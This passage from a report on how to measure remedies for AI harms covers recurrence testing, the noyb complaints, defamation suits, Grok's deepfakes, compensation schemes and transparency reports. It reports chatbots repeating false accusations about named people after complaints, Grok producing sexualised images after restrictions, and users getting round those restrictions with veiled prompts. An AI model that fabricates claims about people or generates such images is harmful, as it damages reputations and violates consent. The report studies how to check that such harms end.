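3. Mark which answers contain the harmful claim, in any wording.
4. Run the same number of prompts after the fix, including some that the team making the fix has never seen.
5. Repeat the test on every product that uses the model, and after every model update.

Unless the same prompts were run before the fix, a clean result afterwards may mean only that the prompts were poor at eliciting the harmful output. Each product needs its own test because a search engine, a chatbot and a voice assistant may use the same model with different instructions and filters.

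Suppose the directory adds a chatbot, and testers ask it 400 different questions about Keller. Before the fix, 24 answers (6%) contain the false licence claim, and afterwards none do. The fix has clearly helped, but as with the zero removals in the X audit, the true rate may be above zero. A standard approximation, the rule of three, gives the limit:

highest plausible recurrence rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

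For 400 clean runs, the upper limit on the recurrence rate is 0.75%. At that rate each run has a 99.25% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 400 are clean is 0.9925^400, or about 5%. (The interval for the X audit allowed only a 2.5% chance, which would put the limit here at about 0.9%.) If people made a million relevant queries, a rate of 0.75% would mean 7,500 recurrences.

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,750 runs in all if one false answer turns up. How low the rate has to be depends on how often people ask. People might ask about Keller 200 times a year, so even a rate of 0.75% would produce only one or two false answers a year, but one could reach a future employer.

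As in the X audit, repeating the same case adds little evidence. If the testers had asked 40 questions ten times each, and the wording of a question largely determined whether the false claim appeared, the results would count as little more than 40 independent trials. The limit would then be about 7.5%, which is higher than the rate before the fix.

Reading 3,000 answers by hand would take a long time, so testers will probably use another AI model to flag the false ones. They can test that model on the 24 false answers they already have, plus some reworded ones. If it catches only 90% of them, the number of runs with no flagged answer needed for the 0.1% limit rises from 3,000 to about 3,300.

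The test should also count what the fix has suppressed. These invented results compare a filter on Keller's name with a check of licence claims against the professional register:

| Answers | Before the fix | Name filter | Register check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about Keller | 24 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Correct answer about Keller | 350 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 370 of 400 |
| Correct answer about a namesake | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

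Both fixes stop the false claim, but the name filter also prevents patients from finding Keller or the other Ruth Keller through the chatbot.

### The noyb complaints

noyb has filed two complaints about false personal data in ChatGPT, and neither has a published decision. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies this person as Max Schrems, noyb's founder, who had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and learned that this was impossible. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could only block the data on certain prompts. The Austrian authority tried to settle the matter and later decided that it did not have sole jurisdiction. A complaint-handling unit at the Irish data protection authority took over the case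 in January 2025, and it was still pending late that year, according to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb then filed his complaint with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. By then OpenAI had released a version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. In the complaint, noyb called a repeat less likely, but in its press statement the same day it said ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Neither document reports how many times anyone asked. DLN News (2025) searched his name a couple more times and got other false statements but not the murder claim. A test for the murder claim alone would count this as a success, although ChatGPT was still producing false statements about Holmen.

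The case was still pending on 24 November 2026, with Ireland as the lead authority and no entry in noyb's log since June 2025. The improvement Holmen got came from a general product change, not from a decision on his complaint.

noyb argues that hiding false data isn't enough, because the GDPR also covers data that a company processes internally, and that nobody can be certain the data is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. For the person harmed, what other people read matters most, so a well-tested filter or search function can be a real remedy. But noyb's argument has practical force too. If the model can still produce the murder story, it may return in any product or setting that answers without searching the web.

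### Defamation suits

Lawsuits over false AI statements have so far brought claimants few remedies. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's overview from June, describes the early US cases as struggling because courts often find no liability, especially where the company displayed a disclaimer or the claimant can't prove harm. The main cases stand as follows:

| Claimant and defendant | False statement | Latest reported step |
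|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, a radio host, against OpenAI (Georgia) | He embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company, against Google (Minnesota) | The state had sued it for deceptive practices | A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026 |
| Publishing house against Google (Munich) | It runs subscription scams | Google announced an appeal in June 2026 |
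| Robby Starbuck against Google (Delaware) | He committed sexual assault and other crimes | The court refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |

Wolf River tried and failed to correct the falsehood with Google's own tools before it sued, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that customers cancelled contracts and that Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

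Starbuck's case has the longest record of alleged recurrence. Judge Adams (2026) sets out the allegations in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, and must assume they are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss. Starbuck complained publicly about Google's Bard chatbot in December 2023. An employee who tried to help him wrote two months later that she had been unsuccessful and had resigned. Google's legal department received his written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Starbuck lists 22 false outputs after those notices, between 14 August and 17 October, four of which placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that the outputs are true.

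The notices matter legally because Starbuck, as a public figure, has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In the Walters case, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known. A false statement that returns after a complaint is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge or recklessness than the original statement, if the claimant can show what the complaint covered. The court has not seen Starbuck's notices, so it doesn't know whether they listed the same claims. Claimants should quote the exact statements and keep dated copies.

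Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge let the allegation stand for now because it was possible. Google objects that Starbuck can't claim the AI habitually fabricates and then rely on its output. Google is right as far as measurement is concerned, since a chatbot's description of its past answers is just more generated text. Google's server logs would be much better evidence.

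### Grok's sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, many X users asked Grok to undress women in photographs. Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported on 7 January that Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and minors. Later that month, xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

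The restrictions did not stop the abuse. Fontana and colleagues measured a rate of about 3% in February and March, after xAI's announcement. Their study has no sample from before January, so it can't show how much the restrictions helped.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website, including some of Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users were getting past the restrictions with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), and Clubic reports that guides to doing so circulated openly. Finding the images proves that xAI had not cleaned up its site, but because some may have dated from before January, it is weaker evidence that the new safeguards failed. To test the safeguards, someone has to enter new requests, including ones based on those guides.

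Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, and X removed some posts. Removing the examples a journalist found helps the women in them but doesn't show that the generator will refuse new requests. In preliminary findings published around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner reported seeing no evidence that the restrictions were effective.

PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* reports that X had reined in Grok by September, but that child abuse material posted by users remained on the platform. Testing whether Grok repeats a harmful output would miss that material, so checking for it requires the controlled takedown tests or searches for existing copies.

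xAI has also gone after users. In July it sued a man who had made sexualised images of adults and children with Grok, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Such a suit may deter others, but it leaves the generator as it was. Two state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November, and Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes the allegation that the company designed Grok to make such images. If that is true, a fix would have to remove a feature, and better filters around it would not be enough.

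### When a case can close

The Munich court (LG München I) had to decide whether a false statement that no longer appears still needs a remedy. Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because its system had revised the text through machine learning. The court accepted that the false overviews no longer appeared, but found that the risk remained because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and, even on its own account, couldn't rule out that its algorithms would display the claims again. Google disagrees with the ruling and calls the errors "specific and narrow" (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The court's standard is demanding, but it is appropriate for a system whose answers vary.

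Keller's first remedy would have passed a check after 30 days, but it failed after 40, when the directory switched to a newer model, so a waiting period alone is not enough. A deployer could close a case provisionally after a clean test on every product, then make the closure final after another clean test that comes at least 90 days later and after a model update. If the claim returns, the deployer should reopen the case under its original filing date.

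After a case is closed, a small test at each update is enough to catch a full relapse. If the claim returned at its old rate of 6%, 50 runs would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A deployer with 1,000 closed cases would need 50,000 runs per update, which software can do unattended. A deployer that rents its model also needs the developer to announce updates in advance, or it won't know when to test.

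### Who should run the test

The deployer is best placed to run most of the tests, because it can reach every product and version and can draw prompts from real queries. But it has a reason to choose easy prompts, so an independent tester, such as a dispute settlement body or a regulator's contractor, should write some of the prompts, keep them secret and rerun a sample of the deployer's tests.

Claimants shouldn't have to run these checks themselves. Holmen would have had to ask ChatGPT thousands of times whether he had killed his children. noyb points out that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, so a claimant who keeps repeating the accusation might add it to the training data.

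Tests of image generators need extra precautions. Testers can use photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, and should delete the results afterwards. The legal limits on takedown tests, including the one on sexual images of children, also apply.

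## Checking that reversed decisions and compensation reach people

The directory has kept the false claim out of Ruth Keller's profile since June, but it has not repaid the income she lost. For many people harmed by automated decisions, the remedy is a payment of arrears, a refund or damages. An organisation can announce such a payment long before it arrives, and a platform can ignore a dispute body's ruling in a user's favour.

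### Promised, received and enough

The delivery rate measures whether promised remedies arrive. It is the fourth share in the formula for the harmed-person remedy rate:

delivery rate = people who received the whole remedy promised to them ÷ people for whom it has fallen due

The invented platform delivered 480 of 600 promised remedies, a rate of 80%. A promise without a date should count as due after a fixed period, such as 30 days. Otherwise an operator could raise its rate by never setting dates.

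A delivered payment may still be too small. The compensation ratio measures this:

compensation ratio = amount received ÷ loss, including the cost of waiting until the payment

Suppose an agency's software wrongly stops a family's benefit of €600 a month for six months. The family runs up €400 in late fees and borrows at 10% a year to cover the gap. The agency later reverses the decision and pays the €3,600 it withheld.

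| Loss counted | Loss | Compensation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears only | €3,600 | 100% |
| Arrears and late fees | €4,000 | 90% |
| The same, with payment two years later | €4,840 | 74% |
| The same, with payment four years later | €5,856 | 61% |

The agency's accounts would show full repayment in every row. The ratio depends on the interest rate, and at 3% it would be 85% after two years. The family's borrowing cost is the fairer rate to use, because the agency forced the loan on them. None of the rows includes distress.

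For a group of people, an operator should publish the median ratio of compensation to loss and the share of people below 100%, counting anyone who received nothing as zero. The average can be 100% even when half the group got twice their loss and the other half got nothing.

### How often AI incidents lead to compensation

*What Comes After Harm?* covers all 1,060 complete incidents filed before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run collection based mainly on press coverage. Its categories of response come from 200 of these incidents, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo looked for each category in the rest.

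| Goal of the response | Actions counted | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry; statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Penalties; compensation; removal of content or product recall | 25% |
| Reform | Ending a product; redesign; changes in law or policy | 20% |

Statements by those responsible were the most common action, at 51%. Compensation appeared in only 65 incidents (6.1%), and AI companies provided it in 53 of them.

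The 25% figure overstates what harmed people received because it includes fines, which generally go to the state. It also depends on how the researchers grouped the actions. The preprint of *What Comes After Harm?* put remedy at 15% and reform at 28%, while compensation stayed at 6%.

The sample can show which responses are common in publicised cases, but not what share of all people harmed by AI get compensation. That share could be higher or lower than in the sample, because journalists tend to cover serious harms and lawsuits, which are more likely to end in a payment, but seldom hear of quiet refunds. Coding errors also matter more for a rare category such as compensation. The model matched human coders on 87% of actions, but if it had wrongly detected compensation in 3% of the other incidents, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases would be false.

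The study also counts incidents rather than people, so a US background-check company's $10.5 million for customers with inaccurate reports counts once, as does the €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay one entrepreneur. The count doesn't show how many people were paid, how much of their loss the money covered, or whether it arrived.

### Tracking promises in development finance

Development banks have a longer record of complaints than AI companies do. Banks such as the World Bank finance dams, roads and power lines, and most have an independent office that hears complaints from people the projects harm. These cases didn't involve AI, but the method would transfer well.

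Accountability Counsel, an organisation that supports such communities, reviewed all 2,270 complaints to 16 of these offices up to 2022 for *Accountability in action or inaction* (2025). From agreements, action plans and other public documents, it extracted every commitment, meaning an explicit promise by the bank or its client to correct, remedy or prevent harm. It categorised each commitment and recorded its status as complete, in progress, planned, incomplete, cancelled or unknown. It also held 45 interviews about 25 of the complaints, asking people what a remedy would look like to them and whether they had got it.

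The banks and their clients had completed 900 of 1,758 commitments, or 51%. They had completed 61% of commitments to change how they run their operations, but only 46% of commitments to pay compensation (53 of 115). About 340 commitments were still planned or under way, and leaving those out raises the overall figure to about 63%. The delivery rate is therefore between 51% and 63%, depending on how many of those 340 were overdue.

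In the main findings, 255 of 1,796 closed complaints (14%) led to a commitment, and 174 (9.7%) led to a completed one. Among complaints that the offices accepted as eligible, the share with a completed commitment is 31% in the executive summary but 43% in the findings chapter. Accountability Counsel publishes its dataset, so others can check these figures.

The interviews revealed failures that did not appear in the documents. In Kenya, the World Bank's management reported that it had completed every action for a Maasai community displaced by a geothermal project, including providing five extra houses. Residents said that 14 families had needed resettling and that the houses were inadequate. In Nepal, an interviewee said one villager had received 20,000 rupees although the paperwork recorded two million. If that is right, an auditor who checked only the paperwork would have wrongly marked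 the payment as complete.

Accountability Counsel's *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm* explains that the interviews covered projects where the complaint seemed to have achieved something, so the failures among these 25 complaints occurred in the more promising cases. Most interviewees also had help from a civil society group, which seems to do more to obtain commitments than to get them completed. Across the dataset, complaints with such help averaged 7.7 commitments, against 5.3 without it, but the completed share was only slightly higher (53% against 48%).

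A deployer could keep the same kind of register, with a due date and status for every remedy it promises. An outsider would then contact a random sample of the people listed, ask what they received and when, and compare their answers with the payment records. NomoGaia's *Access to Remedy* (2026), which describes interviews with hundreds of claimants about industry complaint schemes, argues that the law should also require companies to disclose the remedies they provide.

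### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Three governments have repaid large numbers of people after automated systems helped wrongly accuse them. These systems were much simpler than today's AI; none generated text or images, and two mostly applied fixed rules. The cases are still useful tests of the measures, because software repeated the same mistake thousands of times and the authorities later had to put it right.

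The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a self-learning risk model to select applications for closer checks, but officials' decisions and harsh repayment rules caused most of the harm.

*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), by the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, reports that 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301, so 99% of recognised victims had received this minimum payment.

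In the next stage, parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim additional damages. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had finished 3,300 of these cases (17%), according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. Courts had also set 17,937 deadlines for the recovery agency to make a decision, and it had missed 14,083 of them (79%).

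The published figures give awards but not losses, so nobody can calculate a compensation ratio from them. The average award is about €40,400, and about 60% of recognised parents received exactly the €30,000 minimum. The formula does allow for delay, with €500 for each half-year the problems lasted. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number.

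The number of people harmed is also uncertain. The agency's quick first check failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom its full assessment later accepted. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), so the full assessment may have wrongly accepted some of the 14,805. The ministry did not expressly deny NRC's findings but said it could draw no firm conclusion without reassessing every file. Internal sources told NRC that the overpayments had delayed help for real victims.

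Compensation is still delayed. In September 2026, one of the two routes to additional damages was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). The government aims to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but said in October that this target was under pressure (1848.nl, *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade*, 2026).

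Some harms remain largely outside these figures. The authorities took some victims' children into care, and the government promised to reassess all of those files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the reassessment would not happen for now. According to the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children in a ruling published on 25 November.

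### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple arithmetic. Software averaged a person's annual income across the year's fortnights and raised a debt if the average didn't match what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone with irregular earnings could receive a bill for money they didn't owe.

When Australia's Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government began refunding the money in July 2020, up to five years after taking it. The settlement added A$112 million, about 15% of the sum collected, for the time people had gone without their money, but nothing for distress.

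In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. Even if that sum covered everything still outstanding, the refunds and the first settlement had met only about 65% of the loss (A$863 million of A$1,338 million). An observer who counted only refunds in 2021 would have put that share at 100%.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that flagged discrepancies in claimants' records as fraud, often with no employee judging the case. The agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the software had made alone and found 93% of them wrong. Estimates put the number of people falsely accused between 2013 and 2015 at around 40,000.

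The state refunded about $21 million, but that total doesn't show how many of the 40,000 people accused received their money. Victims also sued for the wider harm, which for some included bankruptcy. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a court approved it in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. According to press reports, just over 3,000 people qualified for a share, or about 8% of those accused.

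| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 43,753 recognised, a disputed number | About 433,000 | About 40,000 |
| People paid | 43,301 received the minimum | Refunds due to about 381,000 | Refunds to an unknown number; just over 3,000 qualified for the settlement |
| Time taken | Still under way; target end of 2027 | Up to 5 years for refunds, 10 for the second settlement | Over 10 years to the settlement's approval |
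| Left out or late | Most additional damages; harm to children | Distress, until the second settlement | Wider losses of most people accused |

### One chatbot loss and the effort to recover it

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a small sum. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused him the discount because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

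Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat and exchanged emails with it for months. He turned down its offer of a C$200 coupon and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In February 2024, about 15 months after he first asked for the money, the tribunal awarded him C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

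The C$812 award looks like full compensation for the loss the tribunal recognised, but it includes nothing for his time. If he spent 20 hours on the dispute and an hour was worth C$30 to him, his total loss was C$1,412 and the compensation ratio was 58%. Many people would reasonably have taken the coupon or given up. The tribunal was cheap and didn't require a lawyer, and he had kept a screenshot.

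### Repayment without a claim

Suppose the chatbot had given the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers, who lost C$650 each. If 2% of them pursued a claim as far as Moffatt did and won, the airline would pay C$13,000 in damages and keep C$637,000. Those 20 customers would receive full damages, but the compensation ratio for the whole group would be 2%. The airline would also have little financial reason to fix the chatbot.

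The airline could instead search its chat logs for the wrong answer, match the chats to bookings and refund the difference. If it found 900 of the 1,000 customers, the ratio would rise to 90%. It might also pay a total of C$65,000 to 100 people who never relied on the answer, but that is a modest price for helping 880 more people and probably less than it would cost to examine 1,000 claims.

Australia's refunds worked much like this. The government knew whom it had charged and how much, so it could pay people without asking them to prove anything, as long as it had their current bank details. Outdated details are usually a small obstacle. When the Dutch recovery agency owes parents a penalty payment for a late decision, it misses the payment deadline in about 3% of cases, mainly because it has no valid account number and can't reach the parent (Tweede Kamer).

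The Dutch case is the strongest argument against paying people without individual proof. If NRC's reporting is right, at least 20,000 wrong payments of €30,000 or more cost €600 million. But the Dutch scheme paid a large flat sum to people who had applied, and the sum bore little relation to what each had lost. Automatic repayment is safest when the sums are small and the organisation can calculate each loss from its own records. For larger losses, the organisation can refund the recorded amount at once and assess the rest individually, without making people give up their claim to the rest to get the first payment.

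Repayment of this kind depends on knowing who was harmed. A deployer that deletes its logs after 30 days, or whose users are anonymous, will still need a claims process. People like Keller also need one, because the directory's operator can identify whose profile was false but not which patients stayed away.

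## Reading a transparency report

Most of the measures described so far need records that only the operator has. Outsiders usually see only a small part of those records, in the transparency reports that companies publish periodically on enforcement, complaints and appeals. A reader has to work out what the company counted before drawing a conclusion from a published figure.

### Taking a figure apart

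Suppose the directory announces that it "resolved 95% of complaints within 14 days in 2026". Five facts determine what that means:

| What to find | How it could change the meaning of the 95% |
|---|---|
| The denominator | It may include only complaints that the directory has closed, which leaves out the ones it is ignoring |
| The period | Complaints from late December may count in 2026 and their results in 2027 |
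| The definition of a case | Keller's first complaint, her appeal and her second complaint could count as three cases, all on time |
| What the directory left out | Refused forms never became complaints, and most harmed practitioners never filed one |
| The family of measure | "Resolved" includes rejections, so this is a process measure and not an outcome measure |

### Anthropic's banned accounts

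Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes half-yearly figures on the accounts it bans. The page updated in July (Anthropic, 2026) covers the first half of 2026, and the edition published in January (Anthropic, 2026) covers the second half of 2025. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
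| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that overturned the ban | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturns as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturns as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Because an overturn rate depends on who appeals and who reviews, this doesn't prove that Anthropic's bans became three times as likely to be wrong. Several explanations fit:

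| Possible explanation | Figure that would test it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic banned more people by mistake | The share of wrong bans in a random sample from each period |
| One faulty detection rule caused a wave of bans, which Anthropic then reversed together | Overturns by week and by reason for the ban |
| Reviewers became more careful or more lenient | The results when current reviewers decide a sample of 2025 appeals again |
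| Anthropic banned different kinds of users, or different kinds of users appealed | Appeals and overturns by reason for the ban |
| Anthropic decided many of the 2025 appeals in 2026 | Overturns counted by the date of the appeal |

The transparency page contains none of the figures in the right-hand column, so a reader can't choose between the explanations, though the other published numbers help a little. If the ten million extra bans had mostly hit fake accounts whose owners never appeal, the share of bans appealed should have fallen, but it hardly moved. Late decisions are also unlikely to explain the whole rise. They would do so only if about two thirds of the successful appeals from 2025 were decided after the New Year and no appeals from 2026 that would later succeed were still waiting at the end of June.

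If the reviewers are reliable, at least 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. Nobody appealed 96.5% of bans, so the true number could be far higher. The figures also count accounts, and one person can have several.

These figures cover users contesting a ban. They don't cover anyone harmed by what Claude produced, such as a person it described falsely.

The child-safety figures on the same pages use different units in different editions. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic counted 5,005 "pieces of content" that it had reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For the first half of 2026, it counted 15,079 "reports". One report can contain several pieces of content or none, so the figures don't necessarily show a threefold increase. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page avoids this problem by giving both counts, which were 126,597 reports and 126,226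 pieces of content for the first half of 2026.

### The EU's standard templates

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish transparency reports, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a standard format for them. Companies had to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. Very large platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months, and other services report once a year.

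| Part of the template | Who fills it in | Main fields | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of illegal content | Hosting services, including platforms | Notices, items reported, actions taken, median time to act | How many people complained, whether they were the people depicted, how many valid notices the company refused |
| Internal complaints | Everyone gives the total; only platforms give results | Decisions upheld, partly reversed and reversed; median time to a decision | Whether the decisions were right, and whether the claimant's harm ended |
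| Out-of-court disputes | Platforms | Outcomes, median time, share of reversals that the platform carried out | How long the platform took to carry them out |
| Automated decisions | Everyone; notices only for hosting services | Measures and notices handled by software alone; accuracy, precision and recall | How often software wrongly refused a valid complaint |

The share of out-of-court reversals that the platform carried out is the field closest to an outcome measure. Appeals Centre Europe rarely knows whether platforms carry out its rulings, so the field could be valuable if platforms fill it in accurately. It covers only the few claimants who reach an outside body and win.

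The template makes some AI harms visible. It has separate rows for deepfakes shared without consent, but they fall under three headings (cyber violence, cyber violence against women, and protection of minors), so a researcher has to add all three to find the total. Defamation also has a row, but it would not distinguish a chatbot's false statement from a person's.

The time field is the easiest to misread. It measures the time from a notice to the company's action, and the instructions let companies leave out notices on which they decided not to act. If a platform receives 1,000 valid notices, removes ten images in one hour each and rejects the rest, it could report a median of one hour. A zero in the report means that nothing happened during the period, while a blank means that the requirement does not apply to the service.

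Moderation software can be highly accurate and still miss much of the rule-breaking content. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct, recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that it caught, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall in the second half of 2025. These figures are compatible when rule-breaking posts are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and that the software catches 520 of them and wrongly removes 22 other posts that don't. Its precision is 96%, its recall is 52%, and its accuracy is 99.95%.

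### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's figures for January to December 2025. The figures cover ChatGPT, its search function, a developer forum, the video generator Sora 1, and GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. OpenAI publishes the figures in spreadsheets based on the EU template.

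The letter discloses several choices that change what the numbers mean. OpenAI sorts notices by the reason the sender chose, even when its reviewers find a different violation. It counts removing one item and closing the account behind it as two actions. It also records warnings to users under "suspension" of the service, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of people who lost access.

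The way OpenAI calculates the median time for a broad category could hide long waits. It takes the median of the subcategories' medians and ignores how many notices each one received. Suppose that the category for illegal or harmful speech contained these notices:

| Subcategory | Notices | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | 900 | 240 hours |
| Discrimination | 50 | 2 hours |
| Hate speech | 50 | 4 hours |

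The published median for the category would be 4 hours, even though at least 450 of the 1,000 notices took ten days or more. OpenAI deserves credit for stating the method, because a reader who knows it can use the subcategories instead.

On errors, OpenAI's report for 2024 says that people review appeals against account terminations. It also reports a 42% improvement in an internal test of the software that moderates GPTs, but a reader can't tell from that figure how many GPTs the software removed by mistake.

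OpenAI's main transparency page gives figures only for government data requests and child-safety reports. It has no figures on complaints from people ChatGPT described falsely or Sora depicted.

In an outside test of OpenAI's EU reporting form, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT when Brandstätter (2025) described the findings that October in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. With only 20 reports, the true response rate could be as high as 25%, even if OpenAI handled each report separately. A missing reply is a process failure, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed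 anything in response to the report.

### Google's complaint figures

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the data that very large services submitted for July to December 2025. Google Search received 17.8 million internal complaints but gave no breakdown of their outcomes. The services that did report outcomes fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided.

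The gap is probably lawful, since only online platforms have to fill in the results, and Google Search is a search engine. The 17.8 million may include complaints from both website owners whose pages disappeared from search results and people who wanted something taken down. The template has no row for AI Overviews, so a reader can't tell how many complaints concerned them.

As a platform, YouTube had to publish its complaint results. It reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the 7 million complaints it resolved. It also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". A platform can leave a person's complaints unprocessed during such a suspension, and the figures don't show how many of the complaints behind the suspensions were valid.

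The table shows how far the publications of all three companies cover people harmed by outputs.

| Publication | Complaints from people depicted or described | Time to remedy | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency page | No | No | Overturned bans only |
| OpenAI's main transparency page | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's EU report | Notices by type of content, without identifying who sent them | Median time to act, which may leave out refusals | Actions taken, but not whether the harm stayed fixed |
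| Google Search, EU data | Not separated from other complaints | No time to remedy for harmed people | None for internal complaints |

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also uses the EU template. It covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude's website and app that fall under the Act. Anthropic says the format doesn't always suit such a service. The objection is reasonable, because the template is designed mainly for content that users post, but most of what Claude's users see is text that the model generates.

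### How reliable the data are

Researchers can check some of these figures against the EU's database of moderation decisions, where platforms must record each restriction they impose. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million entries from its first 100 days and found widespread inconsistencies, especially at X. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that many platforms did not clearly explain how they produced the statistics in their reports.

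The standard template was supposed to help, but it has so far fixed the format more than the content. *Disarranged Harmonization* compared the first standardised reports of eight large social media platforms with 630 million database entries from the same six months, and found problems at all eight. The numbers of actions that platforms took after notices from the public should roughly match:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
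|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | None identified | 388,095 |

The comparison can't show which source is right, and some platforms may have interpreted the categories differently. But an estimate of how many complaints led to action would be almost 600 times smaller if it were based on Snapchat's report instead of the database.

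The database's information on AI is particularly unreliable. X labelled nearly all of its 218,000 entries as synthetic media, which would mean that it moderated almost nothing else. TikTok never used that label. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Counts of deepfakes or automated decisions from the database are therefore misleading. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that vague and inconsistent entries persisted about a year after the database's launch.

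Companies can correct their reports, so a researcher should record which version a figure comes from. Snap published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026 and issued a new version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April.

### What the designation of ChatGPT adds

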